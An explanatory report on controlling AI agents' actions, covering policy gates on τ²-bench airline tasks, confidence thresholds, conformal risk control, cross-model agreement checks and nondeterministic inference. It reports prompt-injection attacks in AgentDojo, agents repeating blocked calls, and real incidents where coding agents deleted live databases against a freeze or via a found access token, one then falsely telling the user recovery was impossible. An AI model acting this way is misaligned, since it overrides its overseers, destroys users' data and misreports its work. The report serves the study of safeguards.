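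Even with permissive tools, the gain depends on how often the work leads the agent into a violation. On eight airline tasks that were especially likely to do so, the gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12. A company that tests a gate only on the cases best known for violations will therefore overestimate how much it helps in ordinary use.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tempting tasks but found none, so their positive result comes from one simulated airline. They also wrote the rules from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, then repeated the test with new seeds but no new tasks. Programmers who know which tasks go wrong can unintentionally write rules that fit those tasks and little else. This is less of a concern for the cancellation gate than for the set of rules as a whole, because that gate made 161 correct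 refusals.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a gate on the same airline. They had a language model draft rules from the written policy, then used ordinary code to repair or discard faulty drafts. Their agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a model small enough for a company's own computers. Without the gate, 234 of the agent's 353 calls that would change the database broke a rule, compared with 3 of 116 with it. The number of calls that broke no rule fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate mostly removed violations. The count of 234 depends on a strict reading of when the agent must ask the customer for confirmation, and a looser reading lowers the violation rate without the gate from 66.3% to 36.8%. As in the earlier study, the clearer benefit was in consistency, since task success rose significantly when two, three or four runs all had to succeed, but not for single runs.

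### What agents do after a refusal

On one of the airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini proposed a forbidden change, and when the gate blocked it and returned the reason, the model proposed it again. It failed all five runs this way. The gate kept the change out of the database each time, but the customer got nothing.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the gate's code decides exactly as the formal rules require. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on all three τ²-bench domains. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the gate and none with it. However, the gate lowered average task success from 72.7% to 68.9% when the refusal message stated only that the call had not run. When the message also identified the broken rule and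 gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining loss could be due to chance.

Agents often repeated blocked calls pointlessly when refusals came without an explanation. One of the smaller models had 271 calls blocked while attempting 141 different actions. Explanations cut blocked calls across all models from 983 to 719. With explanations, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases, up from 5.5%. This rate is low partly because the policy forbids many of the other actions outright, so they should fail even when the refusal is explained.

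Reddy and colleagues cautioned that their gates returned reasons, so the agent may have improved partly because it received useful advice at the right moment. In the Lean experiment, task success was two points higher when refusals came with an explanation than when they did not, a difference that could also be chance. This does not settle the question for the airline, but it gives no sign that the messages alone produced a 12-point gain.

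An agent recovers more easily from a blocked action if there is a permitted route to the same goal. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave a planning agent a confidential file and a tempting outside specialist to send it to. The agent could also ask for approval or choose a less rewarding route inside the organisation. In 44 of the 51 cases where a gate blocked the forbidden transfer, the agent went on to finish the job within the rules. The shop could likewise give its model tools for offering store credit or sending a request to the clerk, so that the model can still help the customer after a refund is refused.

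### When rules cost task success

A fixed gate has also lowered success on the airline tasks. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compared its own system, which uses a model to guide the agent, with several others, including ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that checks each call. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, ToolGuard lowered single-run success on the 50 airline tasks from 64.0% to 57.5%.

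| | No gate | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the agent should refuse (24) | 86.5% | 96.9% |
| Tasks where it should make a permitted change (26) | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| All tasks, single run | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| All tasks, four runs out of four | 46% | 52% |

The code made the agent better at refusing forbidden changes but halved its success at making permitted ones, as one would expect from many false blocks. Yet the share of tasks that succeeded four times out of four went up, because refusals became more consistent and permitted changes had rarely succeeded four times running even without the code. A company would buy the product if it looked only at the last row, but not if it looked only at the row above. The choice depends on how much harm a wrongly granted change does compared with a wrongly refused one.

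A sensible rule can have the same effect. Yu and colleagues also tested their gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in documents that the agent reads. For its banking tasks, the policy allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. The attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, but task success in runs without an attack also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the agent must pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. The rule treats that number the same as one planted by an attacker and blocks the payment.

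In a security test, Sankar and colleagues gave their agents read-only permission. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Ordinary success stayed at 75% in the telephone company's tasks, because those tasks seldom require the agent to change anything.

Automatically drafted rules add their own faults. In Yu and colleagues' work, the policy said to authenticate the user before any action, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. No conversation could have begun, because the rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Structural defects affected 37% of the draft rules for the airline. Code can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it cannot find a well-formed rule that is wrong. To catch those,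 Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over runs recorded without gates. On a separate test domain, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs. The replay needs no further model calls, and a company with old transcripts could do it before switching a gate on.

### Rules that replace the model's answer

The gates described so far can only block a call. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested rules that can replace the model's decision with another. A model answered 600 questions about company policies, such as whether a planned use of data was allowed, forbidden, allowed under conditions or in need of human review. A fixed program then inspected the policy text the system had retrieved and could overrule the model.

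Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%. The program changed 401 of the 600 decisions. Of these changes, 181 were corrective overrides, 137 were detrimental, and 83 replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain was (181 − 137) / 600, or 7.3 percentage points, and it varied greatly between the four kinds of question.

| 150 questions each | Model's decision | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Do these policies conflict? | 40.7% | 100% |
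| Does this comply? | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| What does the policy say? | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| How high is the risk? | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence for the rules, because the correct decision for all 150 conflict questions was "needs review". A rule that sent every one of them to a person, regardless of content, would also score 100%. On the remaining 450 questions, the rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that a company should use such rules only for questions with clear criteria, such as an explicit prohibition or a missing document. Risk ratings require interpretation, which fixed rules handle badly. The study also shares a weakness with the airline study, because its designers used earlier results on the same 600 questions to develop the rules. The policies were short invented texts, and a single expert supplied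 the correct answers.

### Calculating before the model proposes

Ordinary code can also do part of the work in advance, so the gate has less to reject. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, asked two leading models of the time, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how to invest small sums. They checked whether a broker could carry out the advice within the customer's cash, the list of permitted shares and some fee rules, and did not score it by its returns.

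The broker in their scenarios charges 2.50 dollars for every 1,000 dollars of an order or part of it, so the fee for an order of *a* dollars is

f(a) = ⌈a / 1000⌉ × 2.50,

where the brackets mean rounding up. One order for 900 dollars costs 2.50, but two orders for 450 cost 5. The check rejects a split that raises the total fee. It also rejects any order below 250 dollars, because the fee would then exceed 1% of the amount.

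On 24 difficult scenarios with three runs each, GPT-5.5 gave valid recommendations in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 53%. Stating the rules in the prompt changed these rates to 58% and 57%. When the prompt included fee calculations already done by code, the rates rose to 100% and 99%. GPT-5.5's invalid orders had all been arithmetic errors, while Opus 4.8 had often named shares without giving amounts. A gate alone would have correctly blocked nearly half of the recommendations made without these calculations, but left the customer with no advice. The shop could likewise put the remaining refundable amount, 120 dollars for the headphones, in the model's prompt instead of waiting for it to propose 180.

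Barbieri and colleagues also found that agreement with a good reference is a poor substitute for checking the rules. They built an artificial adviser that chose almost the same shares as their reference program but split its orders wastefully. In 42% of its runs, it picked all the shares that the reference would have bought and still broke a rule, so comparing only the names of the shares would have missed the violation.

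### Written instructions without enforcement

In the airline study, Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well as the gates. Other experiments suggest that wording can make a large difference. In the study by X, agents with no rule about the confidential file violated the owner's restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A short rule in the prompt reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero. The detailed rule matched one gate and did better than another, which allowed 22 violations because it relied on a permission label that the agent could change.

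Instructions are less effective when the situation pushes the agent towards a violation. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents that had not seen the policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of scenarios designed to provoke them. Agents with the policy in their prompt still did so in about 13 to 15%. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems of programming agents. The system whose code limited the number of steps and protected certain files stayed within its execution policy, while the system with rules only in its prompts did not. The two systems also differed in other ways, so enforcing rules in code may not explain the whole difference.

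In the best-known failure outside the laboratory, a programming agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he recovered by hand. The agent could reach the live database from the development environment, so the freeze worked only if the model followed its instructions.

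Replit's chief executive wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can view most apps' live data only through a read-only copy. With that restriction, protecting the data no longer depends on the model following the freeze.

In April 2026, a similar loss occurred despite an existing safeguard. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call, causing a 30-hour outage. According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by Abdelwahab for the hosting company, Railway, the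 agent had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the entire account. Users who deleted a database through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. This was a failure of complete mediation because the protection covered only the route that people normally used.

Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes. A person can reverse a deletion during those two days, before it becomes final. Unlike a gate, the delay doesn't depend on an assessment of whether the deletion is right, so it cannot produce a false block.

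## How confident must a model be before its answer is used unreviewed?

Gates like those on the airline's tools check a proposal against facts in a database. Many decisions depend on something no database holds, such as whether a customer's account of a broken hinge is believable. A model can still recommend granting or denying a refund, and the shop can set a threshold for the probability that the recommendation is right. The gate commits the recommendation if its probability is above the threshold and escalates it if the probability is below.

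### The price of a check and the price of a mistake

Suppose a review takes four dollars' worth of the clerk's time (r = 4), a wrong decision that takes effect costs the shop 100 dollars (e = 100), and the clerk catches every mistake. If the model is right with probability p, committing its recommendation costs (1 − p) · e on average, while a review costs r every time. The shop should commit when

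(1 − p) · e ≤ r, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − r/e.

With these costs the threshold is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. A recommendation with a 90% chance of being right is worth checking, because committing it without review costs 10 dollars on average and checking it costs 4 dollars.

Chow published this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that for language-model agents this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other, provided that p is accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In an example from *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to a person if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%. The gate doesn't need an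 exact p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

The same arithmetic gives a reason for the shop's dollar limit. If a wrong refund costs the shop the amount it paid out, then e is the amount of the refund, and the rule is to commit any refund of up to r/(1 − p). If a review costs four dollars, the limit should be 100 dollars for a model that is right 96% of the time and 20 dollars for one that is right 80% of the time.

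### When the clerk misses mistakes

Real reviewers let some errors through. If the clerk catches only a share d of them, a review costs her time plus the errors she misses, and the shop should commit when

A model's answer can be used unreviewed when the expected loss without review is no greater than the expected loss with it. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, e the loss from using a wrong answer, r the loss from the time and effort of a review, and d the probability that a review catches and corrects an error. The condition is then (1 − p) · e ≤ r + (1 − p) · (1 − d) · e, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − r/(d · e).

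The last two columns of the table show the average cost of each choice for a recommendation with a 90% chance of being right.

| Share of errors the clerk catches | Threshold | Cost of reviewing | Cost of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 4 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Half | 0.92 | 9 dollars | 10 dollars |
| A fifth | 0.80 | 12 dollars | 10 dollars |

A shop with worse reviewers should commit more answers without review. Those answers are no safer than before, but reviewing them is no longer worth the four dollars it costs. If the clerk catches 4% of errors or fewer, the threshold falls to zero and the shop should stop paying for reviews. A later section covers measurements of how many errors people catch in practice.

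The formula assumes that the clerk never spoils a correct answer, although in the experiment on used-car prices by Mishra and colleagues most overrides did exactly that. If she changes a share s of the correct recommendations into wrong ones, at the same cost e, the threshold becomes

p ≥ (d − r/e) / (d + s).

For a clerk who catches half of the errors and spoils one correct answer in 20, it drops from 0.92 to about 0.84.

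The formula also treats d as a constant. A clerk who gets 300 cases a day will probably catch a smaller share of errors than one who gets 30, so a stricter threshold can make each review worse. A dishonest customer's story that fools the model may also fool the clerk, so d could be lowest for the errors that matter most.

### Calibration

This works only if p is accurate. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, nine in ten of the answers to which it gives 90% are right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that any constant bias raises the expected cost. If a model overstates its chances by 10 points, a threshold of 0.96 becomes one of 0.86, and the shop would commit recommendations that cost it up to 14 dollars each on average to save four. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had shown that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when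 the probabilities contain errors. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which applies the rule to an agent that queries medical databases, therefore corrects the agent's probabilities before comparing them with the threshold.

The gate needs confidence scores that are calibrated and that also rank right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 76% of the time and attaches "76%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance scores 0.5.

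Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. If the model's confidence figures are too high but in the right order, the shop can check how often its "97%" answers were right in old cases and use that share instead. Adjusting the figures this way does not fix a poor ranking.

### What models' confidence is worth

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collected 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence and sorted them into three types. The application can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or generate several answers and check whether they agree.

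The simplest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it, and this works with any model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. Each model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The benchmark used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief.

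A person who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and one human volunteer with a minute per question and internet access scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, though it is newer than several models that beat it. An organization therefore cannot infer good calibration from a recent release date and has to test the model it plans to use.

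A small model's stated confidence can be useless for deciding which answers need review. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stronger models do better, even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then had it attempt 87 of them. Its estimates predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714, which is informative but far from reliable.

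*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a threshold that a shop might use. Eleven models questioned themselves about each problem and answered only if their confidence reached 0.90. When they had to answer every question, 13.1% of their answers were wrong. With the threshold, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions. Of the answers they gave, 89.7% were right, although their confidence in each was at least 90%.

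A company could also let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real past decisions to predict, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, along with a hint about how accurate a simple prediction would be. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing it to a person. The accuracy at which a model escalated half of its cases was about 54% for Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini and 91% or higher for four others, with no consistent pattern by size or developer. In individual conditions, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 too high, although its average estimate of 80% was close to the true 78%.

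Telling the models that a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 0.75, helped mainly when they also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini then made the choice with the lower expected penalty in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%. Qwen3.5-9B became almost perfect after it was trained to write out the multiplication of error rate and penalty. But one line of code can do that multiplication without training. When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model also made up accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84%. It is better for the model to supply p, the probability that its answer is correct, and for the gate to apply the threshold.

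Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that *token probabilities* depend heavily on the text before the answer, although they look more objective than a stated figure because the model produces its text from them. The study fixed the answers of five open models on four sets of questions and varied only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the models' stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which of the two measures was better calibrated. An organization that uses token probabilities would have to fix the prompt as well as the threshold, and many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities.

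Agreement between several samples from the same model is often the best way to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared six scores on eight datasets, and agreement came first on seven, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.82. But the share of agreeing samples is not the probability that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

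Some of that agreement depended on the order of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models chose option D too rarely, regardless of which option was correct. These are older models that don't reason before they answer, and a few of the questions have faulty answer keys. But Claude Opus 4.7, which does reason, was also wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases on a smaller set.

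### Risk-coverage curves

Before choosing a threshold, the shop can test the options on 1,000 old cases with known answers. It sorts the cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate if it had used only the top 100 answers unreviewed, then the top 200, and so on. *Coverage* is the share of all cases in which the model's answer is used unreviewed, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If the model's confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage; otherwise it is flat.

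A manager can pick a point on the curve by assigning a loss to each review and each error, as Chow did. She can also require that at most 5% of committed decisions be wrong and commit as many as possible within that limit, or take the 300 cases a day that the clerk has time to review and minimize the risk given that capacity. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form in all three cases. The gate commits cases with an expected loss below a cutoff and escalates those above it, choosing at random, if necessary, for cases exactly at the cutoff. This helps when people can't agree on how to weigh errors against reviews, for example because one is measured in dollars and the other in injured patients.

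Chow also found that the slope of the trade-off between errors and escalations equals the chance of error allowed at the cutoff. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains this result in terms of diminishing returns. At a threshold of 0.96, the least certain cases accepted have a 4% chance of being wrong, so the shop must escalate 25 more of them to remove one mistake. At a threshold of 0.50, it must escalate two. The overall error rate among accepted cases at a threshold of 0.96 is below 4%, because most of them are more certain than the threshold requires.

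A confidence threshold chosen on old cases may let through a different share of new ones. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, trained a small model to judge whether a list of suggested edits to a text or program would contain what the user was about to ask for, and showed only lists that scored above a threshold. A threshold that let through 20% of conversations from late 2024 let through about 28% of those from 2025. With gpt-6.1-sol making the suggestions, 47% of all lists contained the right request, compared with 62% of the lists shown. However, users saw only 37% of the lists that contained the right request.

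### A threshold with a guarantee

The threshold that looks best on 1,000 old cases may owe some of its success to luck. *Conformal risk control* adds a margin for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that can only shrink as a system becomes more cautious. For the shop, let λ be the threshold on confidence, and let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if the gate would have committed old case i and the recommendation was wrong, and 0 otherwise. With n old cases and a target α, the shop uses the smallest λ for which

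(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case, whose answer nobody knows yet, as a mistake. With 499 old cases and a target of 5%, the gate may have made at most 24 mistakes, because (24 + 1)/500 = 0.05. With only nine old cases, even zero mistakes gives 1/10, so no threshold qualifies and the gate escalates everything.

The probability that the gate commits the next case and gets it wrong is at most α. This bound holds even if the model is badly calibrated and the confidence score is poor, because a poor score only makes the gate commit fewer cases. The proof requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the old cases and the new one was equally likely, so the new case is no more likely to be a mistake than any of the others.

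The 5% is a share of all cases, so if the gate commits half of them, a tenth of the committed decisions may be wrong, which a manager could easily miss. One can't simply substitute the error rate among committed cases, because raising the threshold sometimes removes more right answers than wrong ones and raises that rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for such losses the method can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds the excess risk on the order of √(log m / n) when a shop chooses among m candidate thresholds.

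Kotte adds an explicit margin to the error rate among committed cases. If the gate would have committed n old cases at a given threshold, that threshold passes when their error rate plus √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) is below the target, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 committed cases and δ = 0.1, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the shop must measure an error rate of 6.1% or less to certify a rate of 10%.

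The original method's guarantee is also an average over all the sets of old cases that the shop might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that the threshold from one particular set can give a risk above the target without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also averages over kinds of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies the method to the arguments of tool calls, shows that with an overall target of α, a kind that makes up a share q of cases can have a risk as high as α/q. If a tenth of the shop's complaints are in French, a 5% overall target permits mistakes in half of the French ones. The remedy is a separate threshold for each kind, which requires enough old cases of each.

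No choice of threshold can rescue a weak model cheaply. If the model is wrong in a share μ of cases and the target for committed decisions is α, Kotte shows that the gate must escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases, even with a perfect ranking. A model that is wrong 24% of the time needs to escalate at least 15.6% to reach a 10% error rate. In Kotte's experiments with six open models, the most successful method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

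### When the cases change

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones. The shop might start selling furniture, its provider might replace the model, or customers might learn which stories get refunds. The gate's code hasn't changed and its log looks normal, but the threshold was set for different cases.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* bounds the increase in risk by the *total variation distance* between old and new cases, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If one complaint in ten is of an entirely new kind, the risk may reach 15% instead of the 5% target. When the researchers in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) deliberately reordered a stream of school mathematics problems, conformal risk control with a 5% target reached a risk of 14.6%. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another with a similar task, such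 as a different collection of trivia questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The model was wrong in at least 40% of the new cases, and a gate tuned on easier cases escalated far too few of the new ones.

Fresh cases with known answers restore the guarantee. In Kotte's experiments, a monitor that was given the right answer to every case, committed or escalated, stayed within the target in all 16 transfers. A shop gets answers to the escalated cases from its clerk, assuming she is right, but it has to pay someone to check a sample of the committed ones.

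### Checking one model against another

A gate can also work without a confidence figure, by checking whether a second answer, reached by a different route, matches the first. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested this on 6,000 questions from six public test sets, each answered by eight open models. One model gives the main answer, or anchor, at temperature zero, and one or two checks answer the same question. A check may be the same model with a different prompt, such as one that lists the options in reverse order, or a model of similar size from another developer. Ordinary code then compares only the field that matters, such as the option letter or the final number, and returns one of five outcomes.

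| Outcome | Main answer | Checks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | readable | all readable and matching | commit |
| Disagree | readable | at least one readable check differs | escalate |
| Single fallback | readable | at least one unreadable, none differs | escalate |
| Single fallback* | unreadable | at least one readable | escalate |
| Invalid | unreadable | all unreadable | escalate |

The comparison is a deterministic gate, although models produce all of its inputs. The gate never replaces the main answer with a check's answer. In the shop, the code would compare the models' decisions, such as "grant", or their amounts, and ignore the tone of their explanations.

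Chejarla's original design checked the main answer against a second sample from the same model at a higher temperature, and this check did badly. A check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the main answer's mistake. The next table gives the share of wrong main answers that each type of check repeated exactly.

| Questions | Same model, resampled | Same model, other prompt | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
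| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 46% | 43% | 32% |
| Word problems (SVAMP) | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 72% | 54% | 44% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 77% | 49% | 41% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| Factual questions (NQ-Open) | 41% | 27% | 19% |

The different model repeated the fewest mistakes on every set. It also disagreed more often with right answers, so the gate escalated more of those. Even so, it was better overall at detecting wrong answers than a resample, with an AUROC of 0.819 compared with 0.754. Using both another prompt and a different model raised the AUROC to 0.852, while the AUROC for the model's stated confidence alone was 0.663.

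Taking more samples from one model did not make up for the lack of a second model. *Semantic entropy*, an established method, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are. It scored 0.829 with ten samples from one model and 0.849 with only three samples split between two models. Chejarla's method is therefore no better at detection than other methods that use two models. Its advantages are that its main answer never changes with the sampling and that it keeps a simple record of why the gate acted.

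Under the strict rule, the gate commits only when all answers agree. The models' overall error rate was 23.6%.

| Answers that must agree | Calls | Committed | Wrong among committed | Share of errors escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer, one resample | 2 | 84.0% | 13.6% | 51.7% |
| Main answer, different model | 2 | 76.2% | 7.7% | 75.2% |
| Five samples of one model | 5 | 72.5% | 7.9% | 75.2% |
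| Main answer, other prompt, different model | 3 | 70.1% | 5.4% | 84.0% |
| Ten samples of one model | 10 | 67.6% | 6.3% | 81.0% |
| Main answer, other prompt, different model with both prompts | 4 | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.2% |

The three-call version is Chejarla's main design. Out of 1,000 questions, the models get 236 wrong. The gate commits 701 answers without review, and about 38 of them (5.4%) are wrong, which is 16% of all the errors. The other 198 errors are among the 299 escalated cases, so about two-thirds of the answers the reviewer receives are wrong and about 101 were already correct. By Kotte's formula, a perfect ranking would have reached the same error rate by escalating 19% of the questions instead of 30%.

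Whether this gate is good enough depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. At four dollars a review and 100 dollars an error, reviewing all 1,000 cases would cost 4,000 dollars if the clerk caught every error. The gate would cost about 5,000, with about 1,200 for the 299 reviews and 3,800 for the 38 errors it lets through. Reviewing everything is also better under Chow's rule, because the committed cases have an average risk of 5.4%, above the 4% at which a perfect review pays for itself. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the gate is better, because it costs about 14,900 dollars and reviewing everything costs 15,800.

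Chejarla also relaxed the rule until the gate committed 84% of cases, by adding the highest-scoring disagreements. The error rate among all committed cases rose to only 11.6%, but about 43% of the added cases were wrong. A shop that loosens such a gate to spare its clerk should look at the error rate of the added cases rather than the overall rate.

The 5.4% figure doesn't transfer directly to other work. It combines question sets that the models answered correctly 94% of the time with NQ-Open, which they answered correctly 26% of the time and which accounts for about half of all the errors. Part of the gate's success comes from escalating a set of questions that a manager would have sent to a person anyway. All of the questions also have short answers that code can compare, unlike most complaints about headphones.

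Agreement from a second model is not independent confirmation either. In Ding's study, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions. They chose the same wrong option on ten of those, compared with about five expected from each model's separate answering tendencies. The samples that produced these shared mistakes mostly agreed with one another, so a gate based on agreement would have let many of them through without review. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, and Chejarla found that a check much weaker than the main model adds little.

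The comparison code is repeatable, but the model outputs it receives can change from one run to the next. Chejarla repeated all the calls for 9,600 cases, with the temperature still at zero, and the main answer changed in 7.7% of them. The gate's decision to commit or escalate changed in 5.2%, so about one customer in 19 who submitted the same complaint again would have gone to the clerk instead of getting an automatic answer, or the reverse. For a gate that requires five samples of one model to agree, the decision changed in 9.9% of cases.

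## What record allows a decision to be checked later?

If a customer gets no refund in March and complains in September, somebody at the shop has to find out how the decision was made. The gate is easy to check because it is deterministic, but the model is harder to check. Chejarla's repeated calls showed that a model can answer the same question differently the second time, even at temperature zero.

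### Why the same prompt gives different answers

To write, a model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero it takes the token with the highest score, but the text can still vary from run to run. Each score comes from adding many numbers, and computers round as they add, so the way the numbers are grouped can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because both steps round back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

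The order of addition can depend on how many other people are using the server. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that different batch sizes change how the software splits up its sums. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher, and the text continues from a different word. The shop's model could write "deny" instead of "grant" because the server was busier on Tuesday than on Monday.

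In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the same prompt can produce different texts mainly because server load varies. In a passage that Willison quotes, it noted that servers without graphics chips have the same problem. The usual explanation had been that graphics chips add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, but the company said a model's normal calculation rarely contains that kind of addition. Chugh describes the company's test in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*. The same prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts, which first diverged at the 103rd token. After the company rewrote the relevant calculations to give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

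The first fix reduced throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), though the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs repeatable output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why companies use the method mainly for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. But Xin, Feng and colleagues reported in *Detent* (November 2026) that repeatable output took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

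Some of those existing deterministic modes don't always give repeatable results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of stored intermediate results. They tested four deterministic configurations of two popular serving programs. Three of the four matched every time with the model Llama3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma3-4B. A mismatch in the scores can change the text, though it doesn't always. The researchers' own system, which they verified with machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

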